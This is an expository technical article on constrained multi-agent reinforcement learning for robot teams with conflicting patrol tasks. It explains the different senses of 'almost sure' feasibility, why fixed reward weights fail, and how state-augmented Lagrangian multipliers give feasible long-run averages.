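# Constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning with almost-sure feasibility for teams with conflicting tasks

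## Constraints on a learning team and four meanings of a guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn to act in the same environment. Constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning adds requirements that the team must meet regardless of how much reward it earns. A fleet of vehicles may have to stay within an energy budget, or a group of robots may have to watch each part of a building for a set share of the time. The requirements often conflict, because a robot that is watching one room cannot watch another. Some methods provably meet all of them "almost surely", meaning with probability one. But papers use that phrase for quite different guarantees, and a team that satisfies one may repeatedly violate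 another.

Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a typical case. Five robots patrol a corridor with three offices and three laboratories. Six marked regions must each have at least one robot present for 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 per cent of the time respectively. These shares add up to 210 per cent, so one robot cannot supply them alone. There are also more regions than robots, so the team cannot post a robot in each, and at least one robot has to move between regions.

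### Policies, constraints and multipliers

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, the environment is in a state $S_t$ and the agent takes an action $A_t$. The environment then moves to a new state with probability $P(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)$, which depends only on the current state and action. For a single patrol robot, the state is its position and the action is the region it heads for next. A reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action. The agent chooses actions using a policy $\pi$, where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The agent usually does not know the transition probabilities and has to improve its policy from experience.

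An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward. A constrained one has an objective $r_0$ and a further reward $r_m$ for each of $M$ requirements, with a threshold $c_m$ that the long-run average of $r_m$ must reach:

$$\max_\pi V_0(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_m(\pi) \ge c_m, \quad m = 1, \dots, M,$$

$$\text{where} \quad V_m(\pi) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_m(S_t, A_t)\right].$$

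In the patrol, $r_m$ is 1 when at least one robot is in region $m$ and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of time that a robot is there. A requirement to keep a cost low fits the same form with the signs reversed. The objective $r_0$ might be to save energy. Agorio and colleagues set it to zero, which leaves a feasibility problem in which any policy that meets the constraints is a solution.

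Control theorists worked on such problems decades before deep reinforcement learning. In *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, Beutler and Ross (1985) maximised a time-average reward subject to a hard limit on a time-average cost. The standard book, Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), treats a single controller with several aims, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. Today's learning methods still use this formulation.

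An engineer could avoid constraints by maximising a fixed weighted sum of the rewards. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, objected that no simple relation links the weight on a requirement to the value that the trained policy achieves on it. An engineer who wants a region watched 60 per cent of the time can write that figure directly into a constraint, but would need repeated training runs to find a weight that produces it, if one exists.

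Most algorithms for the constrained problem nevertheless use weights, but adjust them automatically. They work with the Lagrangian,

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = V_0(\pi) + \sum_{m=1}^{M} \lambda_m \big(V_m(\pi) - c_m\big),$$

in which each constraint's surplus or deficit enters with a non-negative weight $\lambda_m$, its multiplier or dual variable. For a fixed $\lambda$, maximising the Lagrangian is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a single combined reward. Its maximum also gives an upper bound on the best value of the constrained problem, because a policy that meets every constraint has no deficits, and its surpluses can only add to $V_0$. The duality gap is the distance between that best value and the lowest such bound over all $\lambda$.

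A primal-dual method alternates between improving the policy for the current multipliers and updating the multipliers. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, hold the multipliers fixed for a block of $T_0$ steps, a rollout, and then apply

$$\lambda_{m,k+1} = \max\big\{0,\ \lambda_{m,k} + \eta\,(c_m - \bar r_{m,k})\big\}.$$

Here $k$ counts rollouts, $\bar r_{m,k}$ is the average of $r_m$ over the $T_0$ steps of rollout $k$, and $\eta$ is the step size. The maximum keeps the multiplier from falling below zero. A multiplier rises when its region is visited less than its threshold requires. For example, with $T_0 = 100$ and $\eta = 0.5$, if a region with threshold 0.6 has a robot in it for only 40 steps, its multiplier rises by $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, and visits to it count for more in the next rollout. If a robot is there for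 80 steps, the multiplier falls by the same amount.

### From one agent to a team

With $N$ robots, the state is a list of all their positions and an action is a list of $N$ choices. Five robots that each choose among six regions have $6^5 = 7{,}776$ joint actions. Fifty robots would have about $8 \times 10^{38}$, so a central controller cannot feasibly weigh every combination for a large team.

The usual model of a cooperative team has the long name of decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. As Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, sets it out, all agents choose their actions at the same moment, each from its own observations, and the team receives one shared reward. A joint policy is a set of local policies, one per agent. If $h_n$ is the history of what agent $n$ has seen and done, the probability of a joint action is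 the product

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} \pi_n(a_n \mid h_n).$$

For the five robots, this replaces one distribution over 7,776 joint actions with five distributions over six actions each. Finding the best such policy is still hard. The time needed to find an optimal policy grows polynomially with the size of the problem for a single agent that sees the whole state, but the worst case is essentially doubly exponential for a decentralised team with partial views. Practical methods are designed to find policies that are good enough, not necessarily optimal.

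Patrol robots usually act on less than a full history. In *Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2024), each robot uses only its current position and the current multipliers. Amato warns that policies without memory can be arbitrarily worse than policies with it. The multipliers make up for some of this loss because they are a running summary of which regions the team has neglected.

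Agents that must act separately can still be trained together. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the training algorithm may use any useful information, including the positions and policies of all the agents, but the trained agents act on local information. Amato notes that nobody has formally defined the term, and counts as centralised any information or coordination that the agents will lack during execution. The patrol robots train together offline, and the algorithm computes rewards from all their positions. In deployment, each robot knows its own position and exchanges only the information it needs to keep its copy of the multipliers up to date.

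### Four guarantees

To say that a policy "meets the constraints" can mean any of four things. Two of them concern single steps. For these, let $h(S_t) \ge 0$ mean that the state at time $t$ is acceptable, for example that no two robots are touching.

1. The expected average meets the threshold: $V_m(\pi) \ge c_m$ for every $m$.

2. The time average along almost every trajectory meets it:
$$P_\pi\!\left(\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_m(S_t, A_t) \ge c_m \ \text{ for every } m\right) = 1.$$

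3. Every step of the deployed policy is acceptable: $P_\pi\big(h(S_t) \ge 0 \text{ for every } t \ge 0\big) = 1$.

4. Every step taken while learning is acceptable: $P\big(h(S_t) \ge 0 \text{ for every training step } t\big) = 1$, where each action $A_t$ comes from whatever policy $\pi_t$ the learner is trying out at that moment.

The "lim inf" in the trajectory guarantee covers the case where a running average never converges. It is the lowest level the average keeps returning to, so a region whose share is only occasionally high enough does not meet the guarantee.

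### An average over runs and an average within a run

For example, a robot in a building with two regions, A and B, must spend at least 40 per cent of its time in each. It tosses a fair coin once, drives to A on heads or B on tails, and stays there forever. The expected share of time in each region is 50 per cent, so the expected-average guarantee holds. But every run leaves one region unwatched, so the probability that a given run meets both requirements is zero.

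Suppose the robot instead alternates between the regions, spending 45 steps in A, 5 steps travelling to B, 45 steps in B and 5 steps travelling back. Every run then gives each region 45 per cent of the robot's time. This policy has worse expected averages than the coin toss because the robot spends a tenth of its time travelling. A designer who checks only the expectation would therefore choose the coin toss, even though it abandons a region in every run.

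The coin toss comes from *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011), which uses it in a process where the agent can never return to the first state after leaving it. In that process, some policy achieves the vector of averages (0.5, 0.5) in expectation, but no policy achieves it along a single trajectory, because the averages in every run end up at either (1, 0) or (0, 1).

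Brázdil and colleagues call the two readings the expectation objective and the satisfaction objective, and illustrate the choice with a file server. A user has a 20 per cent chance of a connection at 2,000 kB per second and an 80 per cent chance of one at 20 kB per second. The expected speed of 416 kB per second is useful to the operator, who serves thousands of people, but no user ever experiences it. A patrol team resembles the single user. A building has one team and one history, so the people in region B gain nothing from other possible histories in which the robot visited their region.

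For bounded rewards the trajectory guarantee implies the expected one, since if almost every run has an average of at least $c_m$, so does the mean over runs. The reverse holds in some environments. If a fixed policy on a finite set of states keeps returning to the same set of states wherever it starts, then by the law of large numbers the time average of almost every run converges to the same number, which is also the expectation. Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský (2015), in *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, note that most work on constrained problems has concentrated on restricted classes such as "unichain" processes, in which every policy visits all states infinitely often. That assumption hides the difference between the two guarantees. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* found the two criteria equivalent for certain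 classes but different, in both their feasible and their optimal policies, for many nontrivial problems. A building in which a robot may park forever is not unichain, so patrol problems are among the cases where the two criteria can differ.

The trajectory guarantee can require memory. Suppose the thresholds in the two-region building are exactly 0.5 each. A robot that repeats a fixed cycle loses some of its time to travel and falls slightly short. It can still succeed by staying 100 steps in A, then 200 in B, then 300 in A and so on. Travel then takes up a vanishing part of its time, each stay becomes small next to everything before it, and both shares tend to 0.5. But the robot must keep a count that grows without limit. Brázdil and colleagues proved more generally that meeting a set of averages along trajectories can require infinite memory, while a randomized policy with no memory can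 come arbitrarily close to them. Lowering the thresholds slightly can therefore remove the need for memory.

Expected constraints can also conflict with Bellman's principle of optimality, on which most of reinforcement learning rests. The principle holds that the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that under constraints on expected frequencies, the only optimal policy can violate this principle, and that constraints on trajectories avoid this. The coin-tossing robot illustrates the problem. Its plan meets both requirements before the toss, but if the robot ends up in A, the rest of the plan gives B no time, and a planner starting from that point would reject it.

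Chatterjee and colleagues study demands that fall between an expectation and a certainty, such as an average that must reach its threshold with probability 0.95. When there are several requirements, such a demand is ambiguous because the probability could apply to each requirement separately or to all of them together. If each of six regions gets its share with probability 0.95, the probability that all six do so in the same run could be as low as 0.70. Almost-sure statements have a practical attraction for a team with many requirements because they avoid this ambiguity. If finitely many events each have probability one, they also occur together with probability one.

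### An average and a single step

What happens in any finite stretch of time does not affect a long-run average. Suppose the team leaves the region with threshold 0.6 empty for its first 10,000 steps and then attends it 70 per cent of the time. After 40,000 steps, the length of the runs in the simulation by Agorio and colleagues, the region's average would be 0.525, still below the threshold. It would reach 0.6 at step 70,000 and 0.693 at step one million, and its limit would be 0.7, the same as without the empty steps. The guarantee holds, but it does not set a time by which the average must reach the threshold.

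That is usually acceptable for patrol shares, and also for energy budgets, since a team can offset an hour of high energy use with an hour of low use. Collisions are different, because even a limit of zero on the long-run collision rate allows 10,000 early collisions. It also allows collisions to continue forever. If robots crash at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, they crash 1,000 times in the first million steps, but the average rate still tends to zero. Discounted totals have a similar weakness because they give later steps less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a crash at step 1,000 counts for about 0.004 per cent of a crash at the start.

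In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, Li and Azizan (2024) impose $h(S_t) \ge 0$ at every step because, they argue, limits on cumulative cost do not ensure safety at all times. Under a per-step constraint, a state can be acceptable now even though no joint policy can prevent a later violation, as when a vehicle is too close to a wall to brake in time. Per-step methods therefore have to identify the states from which some joint policy can stay safe at every later step, a difficulty that limits on averages mostly avoid.

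"Almost sure" sometimes refers to a guarantee that lies between one on the average and one at every step. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, require that the total damage along a trajectory stay within a budget $\Delta$ with probability one, whereas a long-run average constraint puts no cap on total damage. In their example, the agent earns a reward and suffers one unit of damage each time it goes left, and going right ends the episode. The best plan is to go left exactly $\Delta$ times and then right, but an agent that sees only its present state cannot follow this plan because it cannot count how many times it has gone left. Castellano and colleagues therefore give the policy the remaining budget as an extra input, a form of state augmentation. When $\Delta = 0$, the requirement becomes a per-step guarantee that the probability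 of damage at any time is zero, which *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) calls "flawless".

### "Almost surely feasible" in the assignment literature

In the papers on dividing conflicting tasks among a team, "almost surely feasible" means the trajectory guarantee, which comes from a theorem by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues for a single agent. The theorem assumes bounded rewards, some policy that meets every constraint with slack, and rollouts that give unbiased estimates of the long-run averages. If the agent always uses a policy that maximises the Lagrangian for the current multipliers, and keeps updating the multipliers, the time average of each $r_m$ reaches $c_m$ with probability one. Agorio and colleagues extended the result to teams in 2024, and the 2025 paper extends it to robots with intermittent communication links. Both papers write their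 constraints as expected averages and then prove the stronger statement about trajectories. This guarantee rules out the coin-tossing robot, but not a collision or a long period of neglect.

The guarantee also applies to the running system rather than to any single policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues stress that one cannot stop the updates at some rollout $k$, keep the policy for $\lambda_k$ and expect it to be close to optimal. The robots meet their shares because the multipliers continue to be updated after deployment.

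The guarantee also does not cover training. In both patrol papers, the training algorithm draws a random vector of multipliers at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed throughout, so that the robots learn how to act under any multipliers they may later encounter. If a draw puts nearly all the weight on one region, the team earns almost nothing for visiting the other five and may leave them empty for the whole episode. This is harmless in a simulator. Castellano and colleagues point out that primal-dual methods typically guarantee feasibility only asymptotically, and that the number of violations during training may be unbounded. A team that had to learn on real machines among people would need the fourth guarantee, which the theorems on almost surely feasible assignment do not provide.

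## Why fixed weights fail on conflicting tasks and changing multipliers succeed

Good reward weights can be hard to find, and for some tasks no fixed weights work. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues showed this with a three-state monitoring problem, which is small enough to check every weighting by hand. They propose to keep changing the weights while the robot works.

### Every weighting of a three-state problem

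A robot moves between a corridor, $R_0$, and two rooms, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From the corridor it must enter one of the rooms at the next step. From a room it can stay or go back to the corridor. It must spend at least a third of its time in each room and, within those limits, as much time as possible in the corridor.

The robot must spend at least two thirds of its time in the two rooms, so it can spend at most one third in the corridor. A robot that tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between its two options spends a third of its time in each state. That policy is therefore optimal, and the best value of the constrained problem is $P^\star = 1/3$.

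Now suppose an engineer replaces the constraints with fixed weights. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each step in the corridor, $\lambda_1$ for each step in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for each step in $R_2$. (The thresholds in the Lagrangian only subtract a constant.) Alternating between the corridor and room $i$ gives an average reward of $(1+\lambda_i)/2$ per step, while staying in room $i$ gives $\lambda_i$, so staying gives more reward once $\lambda_i$ exceeds 1. The table covers every pair of non-negative weights, up to swapping the two rooms.

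| Weights | Policies that earn the most | Time in $R_0$, $R_1$, $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_2 < \lambda_1 < 1$ | Alternate between the corridor and $R_1$ | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 < 1$ | Return to the corridor after every step in a room | 1/2, with the other 1/2 split in any way |
| $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2 < 1$ | Any policy that neglects $R_2$ | At most 1/2, at least 1/2, 0 |
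| $\lambda_1 > 1$, $\lambda_1 > \lambda_2$ | Stay in $R_1$ | 0, 1, 0 |
| $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 > 1$ | Any policy that spends almost no time in the corridor | 0, with the rest split in any way |
| $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$ | Every policy | Anything possible |

In the first four rows, no policy that earns the most is feasible. One of the rooms gets no time, except in the second row, where the two rooms together get half the time but need two thirds.

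The last two rows include some feasible policies, but these earn no more than some infeasible ones. When both weights are 1, the robot earns 1 per step whatever it does, so the optimal policy earns the same as never leaving $R_1$. When the weights are equal and above 1, a robot that switches rooms at ever longer intervals meets both thresholds, but it earns no more than one that never switches.

So no weighting singles out a feasible policy, and a finer search over weights would not help.

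### No duality gap, but no policy either

This failure seems to contradict a well-known theorem. The maximum of the Lagrangian, $d(\lambda)$, is an upper bound on $P^\star$ for any multipliers. In the three-state problem, with $\mu$ as the larger of the two multipliers, the bound is

$$d(\lambda) = \max\left\{\frac{1+\mu}{2},\ \mu\right\} - \frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{3}.$$

For a given $\mu$, the bound is lowest when both multipliers equal $\mu$. It is then $1/2 - \mu/6$ for $\mu \le 1$ and $\mu/3$ for $\mu \ge 1$, so its minimum is $1/3$, at $\lambda^\star = (1, 1)$. This minimum equals $P^\star$, so the duality gap is zero, but these multipliers belong to the last row of the table, where every policy ties.

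Paternain and colleagues proved that the duality gap is zero for any single agent with bounded, discounted rewards if some policy strictly satisfies every constraint (Slater's condition). Their proof describes a policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time the agent spends on each pair of state and action. A policy's value is linear in its occupation measure, though not in its action probabilities. The set of possible occupation measures is also convex, because for any two policies, some third policy has the average of their measures. The constrained problem is therefore a linear program, and linear programs have no duality gap. The proof does not extend to a team whose members choose independently, because the team may have no joint policy with the averaged measure.

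Long-run averages need a different proof. In the three-state problem, a robot that starts in $R_1$ can stay there forever, or it can move to $R_2$ and stay there forever. But no memoryless policy gives it exactly half its time in each room and none in the corridor, because it has to cross the corridor whenever it changes rooms. The set of occupation measures of memoryless policies therefore has holes. In *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (constrained Markov decision processes), Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) proved that the result still holds despite these holes in finite problems where the agent can travel between any two states, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. Points are missing only from the boundary of the set and never from its corners, and a linear function always has a maximum at a corner. Their theorem covers one constraint, and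 they leave open the case where an agent's early choices can cut it off permanently from part of the environment.

The theorems and the table are compatible because a zero gap concerns the best value, and the engineer needs a policy. If $\pi^\star$ is optimal for the constrained problem, then

$$d(\lambda^\star) \ \ge\ \mathcal{L}(\pi^\star, \lambda^\star) \ \ge\ V_0(\pi^\star) \ =\ P^\star \ =\ d(\lambda^\star).$$

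All these quantities must therefore be equal, so $\pi^\star$ maximises the Lagrangian at $\lambda^\star$, but it need not be the only policy that does. If it is the only one, ordinary primal-dual methods can find it.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that ties are common. A problem with a single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, but constrained problems often require randomness. In the three-state problem, a deterministic policy without memory always enters the same room from the corridor, so it neglects the other room. Yet for any multipliers, including the best ones, some deterministic policy without memory maximises the Lagrangian. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that one can find the best multipliers, fix them and then solve an ordinary single-reward problem.

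The five-robot patrol problem is an extreme case because its objective is zero. If some policy meets every constraint with slack, any positive multiplier makes $d(\lambda)$ positive, so the best multipliers, which minimize this bound, are all zero. With those multipliers, the robots get no reward for going anywhere.

Paternain and colleagues also concluded that primal-dual algorithms converge to the optimal solution. However, their convergence theorem bounds the distance between $d(\lambda_k)$ and $P^\star$ and does not cover the algorithm's final policy. In some problems this difference is harmless. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) describes the same difficulty but proves that, in its setting, the deterministic policy obtained from the best multiplier is feasible.

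### Making the multipliers part of the state

The policies in the table are useful only in sequence. A robot can spend a third of its time in each state by alternating between stays in $R_1$ and $R_2$, with time in the corridor in between. The multiplier updates provide the rule for when to switch.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues treat the multipliers as part of the state. During training, their algorithm repeatedly draws a state $s$ and a vector of multipliers $\lambda$ at random and computes the weighted reward

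$$r_\lambda(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + \sum_{m=1}^{M} \lambda_m \big(r_m(s,a) - c_m\big).$$

Any standard reinforcement learning method can then train a single policy $\pi(a \mid s, \lambda)$ to maximise the long-run average of this reward for every $\lambda$ in the chosen range. The multipliers do not follow the update rule during this training, and the thresholds do not affect what the policy learns, since $\lambda_m c_m$ is the same whatever the agent does.

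In deployment, the robot starts with $\lambda_0 = 0$. It follows $\pi(a \mid s, \lambda_k)$ for a rollout of $T_0$ steps, adds $\eta\,(c_m - \bar r_{m,k})$ to each multiplier without letting it fall below zero, and begins the next rollout with the new multipliers. The policy's parameters stay fixed, but the multipliers keep updating throughout deployment, so the robot's behaviour still depends on which tasks it has neglected.

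With $\eta = 0.5$ and $T_0 = 10$, a full rollout in $R_1$ changes $\lambda_1$ by $0.5 \times (1/3 - 1) = -0.333$ and $\lambda_2$ by $0.5 \times 1/3 = +0.167$. A rollout that alternates between the corridor and $R_1$ includes five steps in $R_1$, so it changes $\lambda_1$ by only $-0.083$ and again raises $\lambda_2$ by 0.167. Suppose that the robot always attends to the room with the larger multiplier, and that it stays there for the whole rollout only if that multiplier is above 1. Starting from zero, with the first tie going to $R_1$, the multipliers climb for 21 rollouts and then settle into this cycle:

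| Rollout | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ | Ten steps of behaviour | Change in $\lambda_1$ | Change in $\lambda_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.833 | 1.000 | Alternate between $R_0$ and $R_2$ | +0.167 | −0.083 |
| 23 | 1.000 | 0.917 | Alternate between $R_0$ and $R_1$ | −0.083 | +0.167 |
| 24 | 0.917 | 1.083 | Stay in $R_2$ | +0.167 | −0.333 |
| 25 | 1.083 | 0.750 | Stay in $R_1$ | −0.333 | +0.167 |
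| 26 | 0.750 | 0.917 | Alternate between $R_0$ and $R_2$ | +0.167 | −0.083 |
| 27 | 0.917 | 0.833 | Alternate between $R_0$ and $R_1$ | −0.083 | +0.167 |

After rollout 27 the multipliers are back at 0.833 and 1.000. Over the 60 steps the robot spends 20 in each state, which is optimal, although in each rollout it neglects one room completely. The trajectory is feasible even though none of the policies along it is. (The table leaves out the step through the corridor before each long stay. The updates correct for it, since each step missing from a room leaves that room's multiplier 0.05 higher.)

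A multiplier works as a memory of the deficit. As long as it does not hit zero,

$$\lambda_{m,k} = \frac{\eta}{T_0} \sum_{t=0}^{kT_0-1} \big(c_m - r_m(S_t, A_t)\big),$$

which is the number of steps by which the robot is behind on requirement $m$, multiplied by $\eta/T_0$. With the settings above, a multiplier of 1 means that the robot is 20 steps behind. The floor at zero makes this memory deliberately lopsided. It limits the credit that a robot can build up by over-serving a room and later spend on neglecting it.

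The multipliers also break the ties that made fixed weights fail. At $\lambda = (1,1)$, any choice is equally good for the robot, but its behavior over ten steps changes the multipliers unless it gives each room exactly its share.

### Why bounded multipliers give feasible averages

The theorem behind this method assumes that some policy exceeds every threshold by at least a fixed margin $C > 0$, that no deviation $r_m - c_m$ exceeds a bound $B$ in size, and that each rollout gives unbiased estimates of the long-run averages. Under these assumptions, if the agent maximises the Lagrangian in every rollout, almost every trajectory meets every threshold, and the expected long-run average of the objective is at least $P^\star - \eta B^2/2$.

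The feasibility half follows from a short calculation. The floor at zero can only raise a multiplier, so each update gives $\lambda_{m,k+1} \ge \lambda_{m,k} + \eta(c_m - \bar r_{m,k})$. Adding up $K$ updates and rearranging,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \bar r_{m,k} \ \ge\ c_m - \frac{\lambda_{m,K} - \lambda_{m,0}}{\eta K}.$$

If the multiplier stays bounded, the last term shrinks to zero and the average reaches its threshold. In the cycle above no multiplier exceeds 1.083, so after 1,000 rollouts each room can be at most 22 steps short out of 10,000. The inequality holds for any policy, even a badly trained one, so it is a useful check on a deployed robot. If a requirement stays unmet by a fixed margin, its multiplier must grow in proportion to time.

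The margin $C$ keeps the multipliers bounded. If $\pi^\dagger$ is the policy with margin $C$, then $d(\lambda) \ge V_0(\pi^\dagger) + C\sum_m \lambda_m$, so large multipliers push the dual function far above its minimum. A standard calculation for gradient descent gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\lambda_{k+1} - \lambda^\star\|^2 \,\big|\, \lambda_k\big] \ \le\ \|\lambda_k - \lambda^\star\|^2 - 2\eta\big(d(\lambda_k) - P^\star\big) + \eta^2 B^2,$$

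so on average the multipliers move back towards $\lambda^\star$ whenever $d(\lambda_k)$ exceeds $P^\star$ by more than $\eta B^2/2$. In the three-state problem, a policy that spends 40 per cent of its time in each room has a margin of 0.067. With $\eta = 0.5$, the pull towards $\lambda^\star$ then operates whenever the two multipliers add up to more than about 4.1. In the cycle they never add up to more than 2.

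Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude from this that the multipliers are unlikely to be large at any given time, and directly infer feasibility with probability one. That inference needs a further, standard argument, because unlikely events can still happen infinitely often. The multipliers move by a bounded amount at each update and drift back when they are large, so the probability that $\lambda_k$ exceeds a fixed fraction of $k$ falls exponentially in $k$. With probability one, $\lambda_k$ therefore exceeds that fraction only finitely often.

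A fixed step size can lower the objective by at most $\eta B^2/2$. In the theorem, $B$ bounds each deviation separately, but the proof uses it to bound the length of the whole vector of deviations, so $B^2$ can grow in proportion to the number of requirements. In the three-state problem, $B^2 = (2/3)^2 + (1/3)^2 = 5/9$. With $\eta = 0.5$, the theorem therefore guarantees that the robot spends at least $0.333 - 0.139 = 0.194$ of its time in the corridor, much less than the 0.333 in the cycle. A step size of 0.01 would reduce the possible loss to 0.003, but the robot would have to be 1,000 steps behind, instead of 20, before a multiplier reached 1.

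Real rollouts rarely give unbiased estimates, because each begins where the last one ended and ten steps give a poor estimate of a long-run average. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore prove a second version of the result for rollouts long enough to make the bias small. It keeps the feasibility guarantee but loses a little more of the objective. It also requires the dual function to rise fast enough away from its minimum that small errors cannot reverse the multipliers' drift toward it. Both versions assume the policy maximises the Lagrangian exactly, which a trained neural network does only approximately.

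### Four regions, and slower switching without augmentation

In the larger test by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, one agent moves in a continuous 10-by-10 square with four marked regions. It must spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in them, and the objective is zero. They trained the policy with a policy-gradient method for a million iterations, using 20-step rollouts, and then checked it by setting the multipliers by hand. It behaved as intended. With $\lambda_1 = 5$ and the rest at zero, the agent headed for the first region, and with two large multipliers it headed for either of the two corresponding regions.

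They then ran the policy 100 times for 200,000 steps each, with $\eta = 0.01$. All 100 runs met all four requirements, and the average run exceeded them comfortably. The agent updated its multipliers after every step ($T_0 = 1$), and a single step gives a heavily biased estimate of a long-run average, so the method appears to tolerate a good deal of bias. But the task was easy, because the four thresholds add up to 50 per cent, which left the agent half its time for travelling or exceeding its quotas, and it had no other objective to maximise.

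An ordinary primal-dual method also changes the multipliers continually, and if it never stops, it works equally well on average. In a run of 400,000 rollouts on the three-state problem, its policy switched between staying in $R_1$ and leaving it, and the time averages met the thresholds. But the method keeps a single policy for the current multipliers and adjusts it by small gradient steps, so it has to relearn what to do after every switch. In one case $\lambda_1$ rose above 1 at about rollout 382,000, and the policy did not switch until about rollout 390,000, some 80,000 steps later. The augmented policy switched in the same rollout that $\lambda_1$ changed, because it had already learned what to do for both values of $\lambda_1$.

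Some of that delay comes from the primal-dual run's smaller dual step size, which was 0.0025 compared with 0.5 for the augmented policy. A multiplier of 1 therefore represented a deficit of 4,000 steps in the primal-dual run, but only 20 with the augmented policy. The comparison shows that relearning adds a lag, but not how long the lag would be at equal step sizes. A primal-dual method also has to estimate gradients while the robot is working, which Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider the harder practical problem.

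Others have since used the same construction outside robotics. *Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression* (2025) trains one neural network across all multiplier values and wireless network configurations, so there is no need to solve a new optimisation problem each time the multipliers change.

### Could a single policy do the same?

An engineer might prefer one fixed policy to a robot that switches forever, and averaging can provide one in principle. In the cycle above, the robot takes 20 steps in $R_1$. After 10 of them it stays in the room, and after the other 10 it returns to the corridor. From the corridor it enters each room equally often. A policy with these frequencies is the optimal coin-tossing policy. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Dong and Wang, 2021) uses this construction, averaging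 the occupation measures of all the policies that the algorithm has produced, then dividing the frequency of each action in a state by the frequency of that state to recover one stationary policy.

Only one of the six policies in the cycle stays in $R_1$, so averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that stays there with probability 1/6. That policy spends 27 per cent of its time in each room and misses both thresholds. The correct average requires a table of how often the robot takes each action in each state. Such a table is easy to keep for three states but impossible for a robot with continuous positions and a neural network. Averaging the networks' parameters does not work either, as Moskovitz and colleagues point out, because the average of two networks need not behave like a mixture of them.

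One can instead store all the policies and draw one at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes memory and that its guarantee holds only in expectation over the draw. A robot that draws one of the six policies and keeps it will neglect a room in every run. Redrawing at regular intervals would fix the averages within a run, but the robot would again be switching policies, without the multipliers to indicate which room is behind.

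Another approach changes the training so that the last policy is good by itself. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to keep its height below a limit. Progress looked smooth when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the agent swung between walking normally and lying on the ground. They damped these swings with "optimistic" gradients, which double the current gradient and subtract the previous one. They also proved that if only the policy or only the multipliers use optimistic gradients, the two can keep circling the solution, so both must use them.

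Lu and colleagues remove the ties by adding a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are. Each value of the multipliers then has exactly one best policy. In the three-state problem, every policy earns the same weighted reward at $\lambda = (1,1)$, so the bonus makes the most random policy the best one. That policy is the fair coin toss, which happens to be optimal. With less symmetrical thresholds, the bonus would pull the solution slightly away from the optimum. The number of policy-gradient evaluations needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum and of every threshold grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$, so a tenfold tighter tolerance requires about 3,000 times as many.

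These methods produce a policy that works without updates in deployment. In exchange, the guarantee of Lu and colleagues allows a shortfall of $\epsilon$ and applies to expected discounted totals, which are a poor substitute for the share of time in a long run. A fixed policy also cannot make up for an unlucky stretch because it does not detect that one has occurred.

### How fast the deficit shrinks

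The state augmentation theorem concerns the limit and assumes that training has already succeeded. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, September 2026) gives a bound for a finite number of steps $T$, counted from the first step of an agent that does not know how its environment works. The bound covers finite problems with one constraint, in the class for which Yu, Baek and Lee proved a zero duality gap.

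They measure regret, which is the total reward the agent loses compared with the best feasible policy, and violation, which is the sum of its shortfalls on the constraint minus its surpluses. With high probability, both grow no faster than $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, apart from logarithmic factors. The average net shortfall per step therefore falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, up to the same factors, so a hundred times more steps reduce the bound on it about tenfold. No algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt{T}$ rate for both totals at once. Earlier computationally efficient methods had only reached $T^{2/3}$ in this class of problems.

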